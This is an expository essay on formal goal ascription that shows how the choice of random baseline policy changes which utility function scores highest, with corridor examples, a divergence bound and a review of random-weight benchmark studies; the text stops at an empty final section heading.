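# How the choice of random baseline changes which goal is ascribed to an agent

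## Scoring a goal against random policies

Goal ascription means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Economists do this when they infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. Machine learning researchers do it through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's behaviour and estimates the reward that person is pursuing. In everyday life, people ascribe goals without a theory and mostly agree with one another. But a theory is needed to explain why "the chess player wants to win" is a better account than "the chess player wants to make exactly these forty moves", even though the second fits the game perfectly.

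One formal way to ascribe a goal to an agent is to score each candidate goal. A goal scores well if it is short to state and the agent serves it better than nearly any randomly chosen way of behaving would. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, set out several versions of this method between 2020 and 2023, though earlier work contains similar ideas. The score is undefined until someone specifies how to draw the random behaviour, and two people who specify it differently may ascribe different goals to the same agent.

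### The vocabulary

Suppose a walker in a corridor with ten forks turns left or right at each one and sees nothing along the way that would help them choose.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations. "Always turn right" is a policy, and so is "turn left first, then always turn the opposite way from last time". Because this walker has nothing to observe, following a policy means carrying out one of 1,024 possible lists of ten turns.

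A goal, or utility function, U assigns a number to each complete history, and higher numbers are better. For example, U could count the right turns in the whole walk.

Agents are often unsure what their actions will lead to, so the theory also requires an environment prior ζ, the beliefs about the world used to compute how good a policy is. The expected value of a policy is the average of U over the histories it might produce, weighted by their probability under ζ. If ζ assigns a probability of 0.75 to the exit being on the right, and U is 1 for getting out and 0 for staying in, then turning right has an expected value of 0.75.

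The description length of an object, written K and usually called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million zeros has a small K, since a one-line program prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because it contains no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

The last component is the baseline ξ, the probability distribution from which we draw the random policies for comparison. For the corridor, one baseline is to toss a fair coin at every fork.

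### The rule

Write π₀ for the policy that the agent actually follows, and V(π) for the expected value of U under a policy π. The tail probability of U is

p = Pr[ V(π) ≥ V(π₀) ], with π drawn from ξ.

In words, p is the chance that a random policy serves U at least as well as the observed one does. The goal score of U is

score(U) = log2(1/p) − K(U).

The logarithm expresses rarity in bits, so both terms have the same unit. Halving p adds one bit to the score, and each extra bit in the description of U subtracts one.

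Anyone who prefers odds to scores can use the weight 2^(−K(U)) / p, which is 2 raised to the power of the score. *PreDCA*, an exposition of a protocol in which an AI would work out its user's goals and then act on them, states the rule in this form: the probability that an agent has the goal U is proportional to the weight of U. (The wording there describes the denominator as the chance that a random policy does worse. That is a slip, and the formula beside it has the correct condition, at least as well.)

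Suppose the walker turned right at all ten forks. Let U be the number of right turns, assume K(U) is 6 bits, and let the baseline be the fair coin. Only one of the 1,024 possible lists of turns has ten rights, so p = 1/1024 and log2(1/p) = 10. The score is 10 − 6 = 4.

The rule also applies to an imperfect walker. With nine right turns, eleven of the 1,024 lists do as well or better, so the first term drops to about 6.5 bits and the score is about 0.5. With eight right turns, 56 lists do as well or better, and the score is about −1.8 because the first term is now smaller than the number of bits needed to state the goal.

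Two more goals illustrate how the rule treats bad candidates. One gives every history the same value, as for a walker with no preferences, and the other is the reverse of the original goal. Their description lengths are also stipulated.

| Candidate goal, after ten right turns | p | log2(1/p) | K(U) | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most right turns | 1/1024 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No preference | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1/4 |
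| Fewest right turns | 1 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 1/64 |

If these were the only candidate goals, the first would get about 98 per cent of the total weight. But comparing two goals requires only the margin, which is the difference between their scores. "Most right turns" leads "no preference" by 6 bits, or odds of 64 to 1. Adding a constant to every score would not change the margins.

The lengths in the table have to be stipulated because no algorithm computes K for every object. A reader in the discussion under *PreDCA* asked how any physical computer could then apply the rule. The reply was that the AI would make better and better guesses at the uncomputable quantities, much as one can estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before anyone has proved it.

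### Why fit is not enough

The second term is needed because every policy is optimal for some goal, so checking only whether the behaviour is optimal for a goal excludes no agent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how to construct such a goal for any policy, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does in each situation and 0 for doing anything else. We can call this a copying goal. For example, a walker who chose ten turns by flipping a coin is optimal for the goal "make exactly these ten turns". The indifferent goal also passes the test, since every policy is optimal when nothing matters. Kosoy has pointed out that the same can be done with beliefs, because any policy is optimal for an agent whose prior is that departing from it ends in catastrophe.

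Each term of the score counts against one of these degenerate goals. The first term, which comes from the tail probability, rules out the indifferent goal because it is zero when every random policy serves the goal as well as the agent does. The description length counts against the copying goal, whose program has to contain the whole policy in some form. Whether this penalty is large enough to rule out the copying goal is harder to settle and depends on the baseline.

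A preference for short descriptions would not single out the sensible goal by itself either. To allow for agents that plan badly, Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward and a planner, which is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, with the agent's biases built in. A pair is a possible explanation if the planner, applied to the reward, yields the observed policy. Any such pair contains enough information to reconstruct the policy, so its description cannot be much shorter than the policy's own. The copying reward, paired with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, is already close to that minimum length. So is a reward of zero everywhere, paired with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the policy. Any sensible pair can also be turned into another of about the same length by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite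 of whatever reward it receives. The new pair produces the same behaviour but ascribes the opposite goal.

The goal score avoids this last problem only because it does not let the planner vary. It rests on the assumption that an agent with the goal U does unusually well by the standard of U, which is why "fewest right turns" came last in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they cannot be learned by observing the agent and somebody has to add them. They argue against inferring goals from behaviour and simplicity alone, so the goal score, which adds a normative assumption, is a limited reply to them. It can be no better than that assumption, part of which is a choice of what counts as unusual.

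### From outcomes to policies

The first term of the score is the older one. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, finding the share that rank at least as high as the outcome achieved, and taking log2 of one over that share. An outcome in the top millionth comes to about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* restates the proposal and gives a small example, in which the second best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter and so counts as 2 bits.

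Yudkowsky added that one can treat plans the same way, by asking how improbably high a plan's expected utility is relative to a measure over all possible plans. If we replace "plan" with "policy", this is log2(1/p). He also hints at the second term in the same essay. He argued that if someone tells you what a mind wants and how powerful it is, the message should let you shorten your description of what happens next by more than the length of the message. Otherwise, you gain nothing by treating the mind as an optimizer.

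Some of the readers' objections to that essay also apply to the later versions. One complaint was that the figure depends more on the size of the space than on what the optimizer does. Another reader suggested using a Solomonoff prior, under which an object's probability falls by about half for every extra bit in its shortest program. A third objection was to the use of a tail probability. Weighing evidence requires the probability of the actual outcome under each hypothesis, but p also includes the probability of every better outcome. If every real optimizer achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The same objection applies to the weight 2^(−K(U)) / p, which resembles Bayes' rule with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior probability, although 1/p is not a likelihood. The reader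 conceded that the measure works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits, which is a substantial assumption that the weighting rule relies on without stating it.

In 2020 Kosoy moved the comparison to policies and made the penalty for complexity explicit. Under this proposal, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal U and a prior such that every policy doing at least as well has a description length of at least K(U) + g, plus a penalty for how far the prior departs from a standard one. Here K(U) is the description length of the goal. The proposal compares program lengths rather than drawing random policies. If the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent takes 500 bits, the goal takes 100 and the prior carries no penalty, then g is 400. The copying goal leaves g near zero because it is about as long as the policy it copies.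 Kosoy also noted that, with the goal and the prior held fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes, with shorter programs given more of the probability. Kosoy hoped for a theorem that intelligent agents have well-defined goals, and contrasted this hope with Armstrong's thesis, but soon judged the first formal version of the conjecture to be false.

The random draw came back in 2021, in the theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism by Kosoy and Alexander Appel. The theory does away with the sharp line between an agent and its environment and describes a universe by the computations it runs. Most of that machinery has no bearing on the baseline. The part that does is Definition 1.6, which gives the intelligence of a program G as

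g = −log Pr[ loss(π) ≤ loss(π₀) ], with π drawn from ξ.

Here π₀ is the policy that G implements, and loss(π) is the loss that the theory assigns to π under the prior ζ. Kosoy and Appel call ξ the "baseline policy mixture". They devote one sentence to how to choose it, saying without derivation that it makes sense to use simplicity priors for both ξ and ζ.

The inequality in Definition 1.6 points the other way from the one in the formula for p because a loss is the negative of a utility. Smaller losses are better, so "at least as good" becomes ≤, and the two conditions select the same policies. An early version of *PreDCA* switched from losses to utilities but kept the old inequality sign. A reader noticed that a capable agent, which beats most random policies, would then have a probability near 1 in the denominator, giving a low weight to the goal it served best.

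Definition 1.6 takes the goal as given, so it doesn't need a term for the goal's length. *PreDCA* subtracts that length, K(U), because it asks which goal the program has. Kosoy's 2023 agency measures have this subtraction built in. They rate a policy by the best result it can get across all computable goals. The main version again uses the length of the shortest program that does as well, while two variants use a tail probability under ξ. The natural goals to ascribe are those that reach or come close to the maximum, so the method may return several goals for one agent.

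### Where the choices enter

A goal's score depends on the environment prior and the baseline distribution over policies, as well as on the agent's behaviour. In the corridor, the environment prior makes no difference because the turns fix the history, but the baseline matters a great deal. Ten right turns are rare if a fair coin decides each turn, but common in a population of policies that mostly turn right, so p is higher against that population. One reader of *PreDCA* asked "What prior over policies?" and was told "Some kind of simplicity prior", which narrows the options without specifying a distribution.

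Even a simple baseline that makes every action equally likely depends on how the actions are listed. Suppose an observer splits left turns into two actions, walking left and running left. The baseline then turns right one time in three instead of one time in two, so ten right turns become less likely under it, even though the walker's behavior hasn't changed.

K(U) depends on the reference machine, the programming language used to measure description lengths. If the baseline favours short programs, p depends on it too. The 6 bits for "most right turns" depend on the language as much as on the goal. Between any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which a favoured explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is extremely long.

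## How far a change of baseline can move the ranking of goals

Two people who use different baselines will still ascribe the same goal to an agent if one candidate is far enough ahead of the others. The lead required depends only on the two baselines, so it can be calculated before looking at the agent or listing any goals. This argument follows from the definition of the goal score and some published facts about probability distributions. It is not a result from Kosoy's papers.

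### The margin formula

Take two candidate goals, U1 and U2, with tail probabilities p1 and p2. Subtracting the score of U2 from the score of U1 gives the margin of U1 over U2:

margin = K(U2) − K(U1) + log2(p2/p1).

Suppose U1 takes 3 more bits to describe than U2, but a random policy is 16 times less likely to do as well as the agent under U1 than under U2. Then U1 scores 4 bits higher for rarity and 3 bits lower for length, so it ranks above U2 by 1 bit.

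A new baseline leaves the description lengths alone. It also leaves alone the set of policies that serve a goal at least as well as the observed policy does. Call these the matching policies for that goal. Which policies match depends on their expected values, and those come from the goal and the environment prior ζ. The baseline only fixes how much probability the matching policies have in total, and that total is p. If p1 and p2 become p1' and p2' under a new baseline ξ', the margin therefore moves by

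log2(p2'/p2) + log2(p1/p1').

### The bound

Let D(ξ'||ξ) be the largest value of log2(ξ'(π)/ξ(π)) over all policies π. If D(ξ'||ξ) is 3, no policy is more than 8 times as likely under ξ' as under ξ. The reverse quantity, D(ξ||ξ'), usually differs.

The probability of a set of policies is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so if each member becomes at most 8 times as likely, the set does too. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove this for general probability spaces in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. They call D the Rényi divergence of order infinity and use natural logarithms, so dividing their figures by 0.693 gives bits.

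Applied to the matching policies, the fact gives log2(p2'/p2) ≤ D(ξ'||ξ) and log2(p1/p1') ≤ D(ξ||ξ'). The margin of U1 over U2 can't rise by more than the sum of the two divergences. Exchanging U1 and U2 gives the same limit on how far it can fall, so

|new margin − old margin| ≤ D(ξ'||ξ) + D(ξ||ξ').

Neither goal appears on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every pair of candidates. A goal that leads all its rivals by more than the sum under one baseline also ranks first under the other. A goal with a smaller lead may lose first place.

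The limit covers any change of baseline, including one caused by relisting the actions, as long as both baselines are distributions over the same policies. It assumes that the environment prior ζ and the programming language stay fixed, because a new ζ can change which policies match, and a new language also shifts the K terms by a bounded amount.

For arbitrary sets of policies, no argument can give a smaller limit. The sum of the two divergences is a known distance between probability distributions, the Hilbert metric. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, give a formula in which this distance is exactly the furthest that the log-ratio of two events' probabilities can move. Here, however, both sets contain the observed policy, because it always matches itself. As long as the baselines differ and give the observed policy some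 probability, this overlap makes the margin move by slightly less than the limit.

### A biased coin

The walker in the earlier example turned right at all ten forks, which fits two goals. Goal A is "go right", the same goal as the earlier "most right turns", with a length of 6 bits. Goal B is "make the same choice every time", with a stipulated length of 4 bits. Only one policy matches A, ten rights, while two match B, ten rights and ten lefts.

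Under a fair coin, A still scores 4. B's p is 2/1024, so B scores 9 − 4 = 5 and wins by one bit.

If the baseline coin instead lands right with probability 0.2, ten rights have a probability of about one in 9.8 million, which is worth 23.2 bits, so A scores 17.2. Ten lefts have a probability of 0.107, which is worth only 3.2 bits, so B scores −0.8. On the same ten turns, the odds change from 2 to 1 for B to about 260,000 to 1 for A.

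The table adds a coin that lands right with probability 0.9, and the "no preference" goal with its 2 bits.

| Chance that the coin lands right | Score of A | Score of B | Score of "no preference" | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 17.2 | −0.8 | −2 | 18 |
| 0.9 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −2 | −2 |

Each of the three goals comes first under one of the three coins.

Changing the baseline from the fair coin to the 0.2 coin moves the margin by 19 bits. The policies whose probabilities change most set the limit on this shift. Ten lefts becomes 1.6^10 (about 110) times as likely, a change of 6.8 bits, and ten rights becomes 2.5^10 times less likely, a change of 13.2 bits, so the margin can move by at most 20 bits. The actual shift is one bit smaller because the two goals' tails overlap. Ten rights supplied half of B's tail probability under the fair coin, and the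 biased coin removes nearly all of that half, so B's p grows by a factor of about 55 instead of 110.

The limit has to use the largest ratio because the agent may have followed one of the few policies on which the baselines disagree most, as this walker did. The more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the log-ratio over policies. For these two coins it is 3.2 bits in one direction and 2.8 in the other. A limit built on those averages would have been 6 bits, less than a third of the actual movement.

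A overtakes B once the chance of landing right drops below about 0.473, so a coin much closer to fair than 0.2 can change the winner. The bound guarantees B's one-bit lead only when that chance is between about 0.483 and 0.517, so it is slightly cautious for coins that lean left.

The divergence bound can also be far too cautious. For the move from the fair coin to the 0.9 coin, it allows a shift of almost 32 bits, but the margin of A over B shifts by only 1 bit. This is because every policy that matches for A also matches for B, so A's tail probability can't exceed B's under any baseline, and A can't trail B by more than the 2-bit difference in their lengths. More generally, when one goal's matching policies are a subset of another's, the more demanding goal never trails by more than its extra length. This limit doesn't depend on the divergence, so it holds even where the divergence is infinite.

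### Long horizons and infinite divergences

When a baseline draws each action independently, the divergences add up over the steps, as van Erven and Harremoës show. The fair coin and the 0.2 coin are 2 bits apart at each fork, so they are 20 bits apart over ten forks and 2,000 over a thousand. A one-bit lead is guaranteed to survive a thousand forks only if the second coin's chance of landing right is within about 0.00017 of one half. No argument about which baseline is correct is likely to be that precise.

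Leads can grow with the horizon too. Under the fair coin, the lead of "go right" over "no preference" in bits is the number of forks minus 4, if the description lengths stay the same. Switching to a coin that lands right with probability 0.4 can change that lead by at most 0.585 bits per fork. After a hundred right turns the lead is 96 bits and the limit is 58.5, so the switch cannot reverse the ranking. For a coin that lands right with probability 0.2, the limit grows by 2 bits per fork and the lead by only 1, so the limit never guarantees that the ranking will hold.

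A divergence is infinite if one baseline gives some probability to a policy that the other rules out. With infinitely many policies, it can be infinite even when neither baseline rules anything out. For example, if the policies are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one baseline might give policy n the probability 2^(−n) and the other 1/(n(n+1)). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, but the ratio of the second to the first grows without limit. Cohen and Fausti call two distributions comparable if each is within a constant factor of the other on every event, and only comparable distributions are a finite distance apart.

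Both divergences must be finite to limit how far the margin between two goals can change. When the baseline changes from ξ to ξ', a goal's score can rise by at most D(ξ||ξ') and fall by at most D(ξ'||ξ). If D(ξ'||ξ) is infinite, there is no general limit on how far either goal's score can fall, and a fall in either score changes the margin.

A weaker guarantee may still hold for a particular agent. The observed policy is among the matching policies for every goal, so p is never smaller than that policy's own probability. If a baseline gives the policy a probability of 1/1024, rarity can contribute at most 10 bits for any goal, and every margin is within 10 bits of the difference in lengths. Margins therefore stay finite under any baseline that gives the observed policy a nonzero probability, however far apart the baselines are.

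A large divergence may also come from details that the goals ignore. Suppose the walker can whistle at each fork, and two baselines give the same distribution of turns but differ in whistling. Their distributions over whole policies may be very far apart. But if every candidate goal concerns only turns, we need only compare the distributions of turns, which are identical, so no margin changes. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that grouping outcomes, as we do here by ignoring whistling, never increases the divergence. So only differences in behaviour that some candidate goal takes into account can change the ranking.

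### Zero probabilities and constant goals

If the baseline gives no probability to any matching policy, then p = 0 and the score is infinite. A coin that never lands right gives an infinite score to "go right", to "turn right at the seventh fork", and to every other goal that the observed walk serves better than an all-left walk does. The scores are infinite whatever the goals' description lengths, so description length can no longer rank these goals, and the margin between any two of them is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

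In Kosoy's 2020 proposal, infinite intelligence means that no computable policy does as well as the agent, so an infinite value is not always a defect. But with the one-sided coin, the value is infinite because the baseline gives an ordinary policy zero probability. Any baseline that gives the observed policy some probability avoids the problem.

The opposite extreme is a goal with p = 1, such as the constant goal "no preference" or, for this walker, "fewest right turns". Every policy does at least as well as the walker's on such a goal, so its score is −K(U) under every baseline. "Go right" is 4 bits longer than "no preference", so it scores higher only if its rarity adds more than 4 bits. Over ten forks, this happens whenever the coin's chance of landing right is below about 0.758. A comparison with a constant goal also needs only one of the two divergences for each direction of movement,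 because only one score can change.

Some goals can't be separated by any choice of baseline. The score depends on a goal only through its description length and its set of matching policies, so how much worse the other policies are makes no difference. For the walker who went right ten times, the goals "the number of right turns", "the square of that number", and "one point for ten right turns, otherwise nothing" all have the same single matching policy. They therefore have the same p under every baseline, and their scores differ only because of their description lengths.

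A change in the walker's behaviour can separate these goals where a change of baseline can't. If the walker had turned right nine times, eleven walks would score at least as high on the number of right turns. All 1,024 would do so on the all-or-nothing goal, because nine right turns earn no points. The number of right turns and its square would still be tied, since they rank the walks identically. They could be separated only if the walker's choices had uncertain results, because squaring can change which of two gambles has the higher expected value.

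## Random actions and random policies are different baselines

The random walks so far mostly came from tossing a fair coin at each fork. A fair coin looks neutral because it treats left and right alike, but so do several other ways of producing random behaviour. "Uniformly random" could mean any of these:

- Fresh actions: choose a new action at every step, with equal chances.
- Random policies: take every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that leaves nothing to chance, and draw one of them with equal chances.
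- Random memoryless rules: draw in the same way, but only from rules that look at the current observation and ignore the past.
- Random biases: draw the action probabilities first, such as a coin's chance of landing right, and then sample the actions.
- Random weights: fix the design of a neural network, draw its connection strengths at random, and let the network choose the actions.

Baselines that weight policies by program length are a separate family. Listing the same action twice can change any of the five baselines.

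### Ten turns to the right

Suppose the walker escapes the corridor only if it turns right at all ten forks, and the forks look alike. As before, a walker that picks a new random action at each fork succeeds with probability 1/1024, or 10 bits.

A random policy succeeds as often as random actions do, although it is drawn from a far larger set. A deterministic policy specifies a turn for every possible history, including those with wrong turns. There are 1,023 histories of zero to nine past turns, so there are 2^1023 such policies. Only ten of a policy's 1,023 choices lie on the path of all right turns, and a random policy gets all ten correct with probability 1/1024. The success rates match because the history grows at every step, so none repeats during a walk, and looking up each action in a random policy is equivalent to tossing a new coin.

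A memoryless rule gets the same input at every fork, so only two such rules exist, "always right" and "always left". Half of them succeed, so the walk is worth 1 bit.

With a random bias, the walker draws a coin whose chance of landing right is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and tosses that coin ten times. The first toss lands right with probability 1/2. A coin that has landed right once probably leans right, so the second toss lands right with probability 2/3, the third with 3/4, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1/11 that all ten tosses land right, or 3.5 bits.

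These differences depend on what the walker can see. If every fork has its own number on the wall, a memoryless rule can choose a direction for each number separately, so there are 1,024 such rules, and only one goes right at every fork. With a random bias, the chance of going right at every fork also returns to 1/1024 if the walker draws a separate coin for each number. The middle column of the table covers a corridor with five red forks and five green ones.

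| Rarity of ten right turns, in bits | Forks look alike | Two colours | All forks differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh actions, or a random policy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Random memoryless rule | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Random bias for each kind of fork | 3.5 | 5.2 | 10 |

The gaps between the baselines widen as the number of forks grows. Turning right at a hundred identical forks scores 100 bits against actions chosen at random at each fork, 6.7 bits against a random bias chosen once for the whole walk, and still only 1 bit against a random memoryless rule.

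The choice of baseline also changes which goal ranks first. When the baseline is fresh random actions, "make the same choice every time" ranks first with a score of 5. When the baseline is random memoryless rules and the forks are identical, it scores −4 and ranks below "no preference", which scores −2. Every memoryless rule repeats its choice in identical forks, so repetition is no evidence of a goal. When the baseline is a random bias, "make the same choice every time" leads "no preference" by less than half a bit.

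The memoryless baseline can also give more credit than the others. Suppose a walker alternates turns, starting with a right, and the goal is to do exactly that. The rarity is 10 bits against fresh actions and 11.4 against a random bias, because biased coins put much of their probability on lopsided walks. No memoryless rule can alternate between identical forks, so p is 0 and the score is infinite. In terms of the earlier divergence bound, the fair coin and the random bias are just under 8 bits apart, while the memoryless baseline is infinitely far from both.

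*Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring how hard a task is for a learning program by the share of deterministic memoryless policies whose value is at or below some threshold. If the threshold is just below an observed agent's value, the share of policies above it is that agent's tail probability. The paper's example is a chain of positions with moves left and right and a reward for moving right at the far end. This closely resembles the corridor, except that the program knows its position, so the example belongs in the last column of the table.

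Abel and colleagues also proved that computing the density exactly is #P-hard, so there is no known efficient method for doing it in general. Policies that are optimal from every position are an exception, because one can count them by multiplying together the number of best actions at each position. This shortcut does not work for imperfect agents, and most agents whose goals are in doubt are imperfect.

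### When the world is random too

Drawing fresh random actions and drawing a random policy give different baselines once the agent can observe chance events, because the tail probability compares expected values, which average over those events.

Suppose an agent faces a single fork with a lamp that shows one of a hundred equally likely colours, and the goal is to turn right. A freshly drawn random action turns right half the time, so a right turn is unremarkable. A random policy fixes an answer for each colour, and its expected value is the share of colours for which it turns right. That share lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for about 96 per cent of random policies. If an agent turns right for 75 of the colours, the probability p that a random policy does at least as well is about 2.8 in ten million, or 21.8 bits. With eight colours and six right turns, the same 75 per cent success rate gives only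 2.8 bits.

The effect compounds over several steps. If a lamp at each of the ten forks shows red or green at random, with no bearing on the exit, a policy that is certain to get out must turn right after every possible sequence of colours. There are two sequences at the first fork, four at the second, and 1,024 at the tenth, which makes 2,046 choices in total. The rarity of "always right" therefore rises from 10 bits to 2,046. The task is no harder in any ordinary sense, since the walker can ignore the lamps.

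Chance that the walker cannot observe has a different effect. Suppose there are no lamps, but the exit jams half the time without warning. This halves every policy's probability of getting out. "Always right" is still the only list of turns that does as well as the observed walker, so p remains 1/1024. But a walk with each turn chosen at random now gets out with probability 1/2048, because it also fails when the exit jams. Estimating p from the fraction of random walks that get out would therefore give half the correct value.

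### A coin-tosser is a single policy

Tossing a coin at every fork is a single policy, with an expected value of five right turns out of ten. If ξ puts all its probability on this policy, then p is 1 for a walker whose expected number of right turns is five or fewer, and 0 for a walker whose expected number is higher. Every walker with p = 0 gets an infinite score, whether they turn right six times or ten.

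The coin-tosser can serve as a baseline only if we treat it as a mixture of deterministic policies, as though it had tossed all its coins beforehand and then followed the results. Definition 1.6 requires this because its ξ is a distribution over deterministic policies. The random bias needs the same treatment. A coin that lands right 99 per cent of the time has an expected value of 9.9, which is less than 10, so we get 1/11 only after the tosses have turned each coin into a fixed list of actions.

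At a fork with a lamp that may be red or green, the random walker could toss one coin for red and another for green, which gives a mixture of four equally likely policies. Or it could toss one coin and apply the result to both colours, which gives a mixture of two. An onlooker can't tell these walkers apart, because each turns right half the time whatever the lamp shows. But "always right" has a p of 1/4 in the first mixture and 1/2 in the second.

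In the ten-fork corridor with lamps, the same ambiguity changes the rarity by 2,036 bits. The rarity is 2,046 bits if the random policy uses separate coin tosses for every sequence of colours, but only 10 bits if it uses ten tosses made in advance and followed regardless of the lamps. So "act at random" does not determine p. Someone has to specify what the random walker would have done if the lamps had shown other colours, because observing random walkers cannot reveal this.

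### Random neural networks

A neural network with fixed weights that always picks the action with the highest output is a deterministic policy. If it has no memory, its action depends only on the current observation. It will usually respond in similar ways to similar observations, while a policy drawn uniformly from all functions from histories to actions has no such tendency. Drawing the weights at random therefore gives a baseline biased toward policies with this regularity.

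Around 2001, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues used random weights to show that some benchmark tasks were too easy. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, adapted the technique to describe tasks. They took five classic control problems and three small network designs, which had no hidden layers, one hidden layer of four units, or two such layers. For each design they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a normal distribution and ran every network for 20 episodes without training. They did this both with and without bias terms, which are constant inputs that shift a unit's output whatever the network observes.

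The best-known of the five tasks is CartPole, in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The controller gets one point per step, up to 200, and an average of 195 counts as solving the task. More than 3 per cent of the random networks without hidden layers or bias terms solved it, so against this baseline an agent that balances the pole almost perfectly scores at most about 5 bits. Oller and colleagues called the task trivial, and pointed out that 1/p is the expected number of random networks one must try to find one that does as well, which is roughly 33 here.

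Fresh actions do badly on the same task. Packt's *Simulating the CartPole environment*, a programming tutorial, reports an average of 22.25 points over 10,000 episodes. We can use that figure to estimate how a policy drawn uniformly from all deterministic policies would score. CartPole starts each episode from a slightly different position. Suppose the controller can distinguish a million equally likely starts. A random policy's actions after one start are independent of its actions after another, so its expected score is the average of a million independent results, each with a mean of about 22. Almost every random policy therefore has an expected score very close to 22. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such averages can stray from their mean, implies that an expected score of 195 has a rarity of more than two million bits.

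So the same skill measures about 5 bits against random networks and over two million against random policies. A difference of a few hundred bits between the lengths of two goals would be decisive with the random-network baseline but negligible with the random-policy one.

The network's design matters too, though much less. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses a point for every step, down to a minimum of −200. Among networks without hidden layers or bias terms, the best one in a thousand averaged about −144 or better, so an agent that averages −144 earns 10 bits. When Oller and colleagues added bias terms, the best of 10,000 networks scored only −158, so the same agent would almost certainly earn more than 11 bits. At least 99.9 per cent of the networks with bias terms never scored above −200, so an agent earns about 10 bits even if it reaches the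 top only occasionally.

They found that bias terms did harm in all five tasks, which they described as surprising at first glance. A plausible reason in CartPole is that bias terms break a useful symmetry. The task's left and right sides mirror each other, and a network without hidden layers or bias terms reverses its push when all its observations change sign. Drawing the weights from a uniform or a normal distribution gave nearly the same results in their tests. For the simplest networks in tasks with a few discrete actions, the scale of the weights can't matter, because doubling every weight leaves the highest output highest.

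### Separating the policy from the luck

The score of a single episode depends on both the network and the starting position. Oller and colleagues found networks with fairly low average scores that still solved CartPole in some episodes. To estimate p, one has to average each network's scores over episodes before comparing networks, because counting good episodes would mix skill with easy starting positions.

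*Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the choice of network and how much from chance within a single network's runs. Its policy information capacity, or PIC, is the entropy of all the scores that random networks achieve, a measure of how unpredictable a score is, minus the average entropy of the scores that one fixed network achieves. The difference is the information that the choice of network gives about the score. If the baseline contained only the policy that picks every action at random, PIC would be zero on every task, however much the scores varied, because there would be no choice of policy.

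The experiment drew 1,000 sets of weights for each of 56 combinations of network design and weight distribution, and ran every network for 1,000 episodes on each of 13 tasks. In CartPole, the total entropy was 3.26 and the average within a single network was 2.04, so about 62 per cent of the unpredictability remained after fixing the network. The average random network got 14 per cent of the way from the lowest score to the highest, or roughly 30 to 37 points, not far above the 22 points from choosing a random action at each step. The goal score uses only the tail of the distribution, where the two baselines differ far more than they do in their averages.

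Furuta and colleagues wanted to measure how easily learning programs would master a task. PIC predicted this poorly, and its correlation with the average results of trained programs was −0.30. A variant called POIC had a correlation of 0.81. It replaces the score with a yes-or-no variable for whether an episode was optimal, with higher scores making "yes" more likely. But the researchers said the biggest limitation of both measures was their dependence on the weight distribution. In a small artificial task, moving the centre of that distribution away from zero lowered POIC and slowed learning, although the task had not changed.

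More recent work casts doubt on both measures. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested them on simulated robot-arm tasks whose relative difficulty they could establish independently. Two of the arms had one joint and differed in length, and a third had two joints. Each arm had to reach a target, either with rewards that grew as it got closer or with a reward only for arriving. For each of the six tasks, they drew 10,000 random networks and ran each for 500 episodes. They also trained agents with a standard learning algorithm, and these agents had the most difficulty with the two-joint arm and less difficulty when rewards were graded.

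The PIC scores for the tasks with graded rewards were in the reverse order, with the two-joint arm easiest at 4.20 and the shorter one-joint arm hardest at 4.01. The POIC scores implied that the two-joint arm was easier with a reward only for arriving than with graded rewards, which also contradicts the training results. Nkhumise and colleagues suggest two causes: the random weights cover only a limited region of possible policies, and the measures do not account for how a learner explores. The first explanation is uncertain because they report that other weight distributions and network designs did not change their results.

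The failure is less serious for ascribing goals than it looks, because PIC and POIC compress the whole distribution of scores into one number, whereas p needs only the part at or above the agent's own value. The plots of average scores across random networks did show that the two-joint arm was harder than the one-joint arms, and that the arrival-only reward was harder than the graded one. They did not show a difference between the two one-joint arms, whose distributions looked nearly the same after rescaling.

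A more basic limit is that sampling can only put a lower bound on the rarity of a performance that no sampled network reaches. None of the random networks for the one-joint arms with graded rewards came near the best possible average. When none of 10,000 draws succeeds, we can conclude only that p is probably below about 3 in 10,000, which means a rarity above roughly 12 bits. Abel and colleagues make a related point about their density, which random sampling can estimate to within a fixed error but not to within a fixed proportion when the true share is close to zero. If a trained arm serves two candidate goals better than any sampled network does, the sample cannot rank those goals by rarity, even if one has a rarity of 15 bits and the other 1,500.

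## Why uniformly random actions favour goals that copy the behaviour

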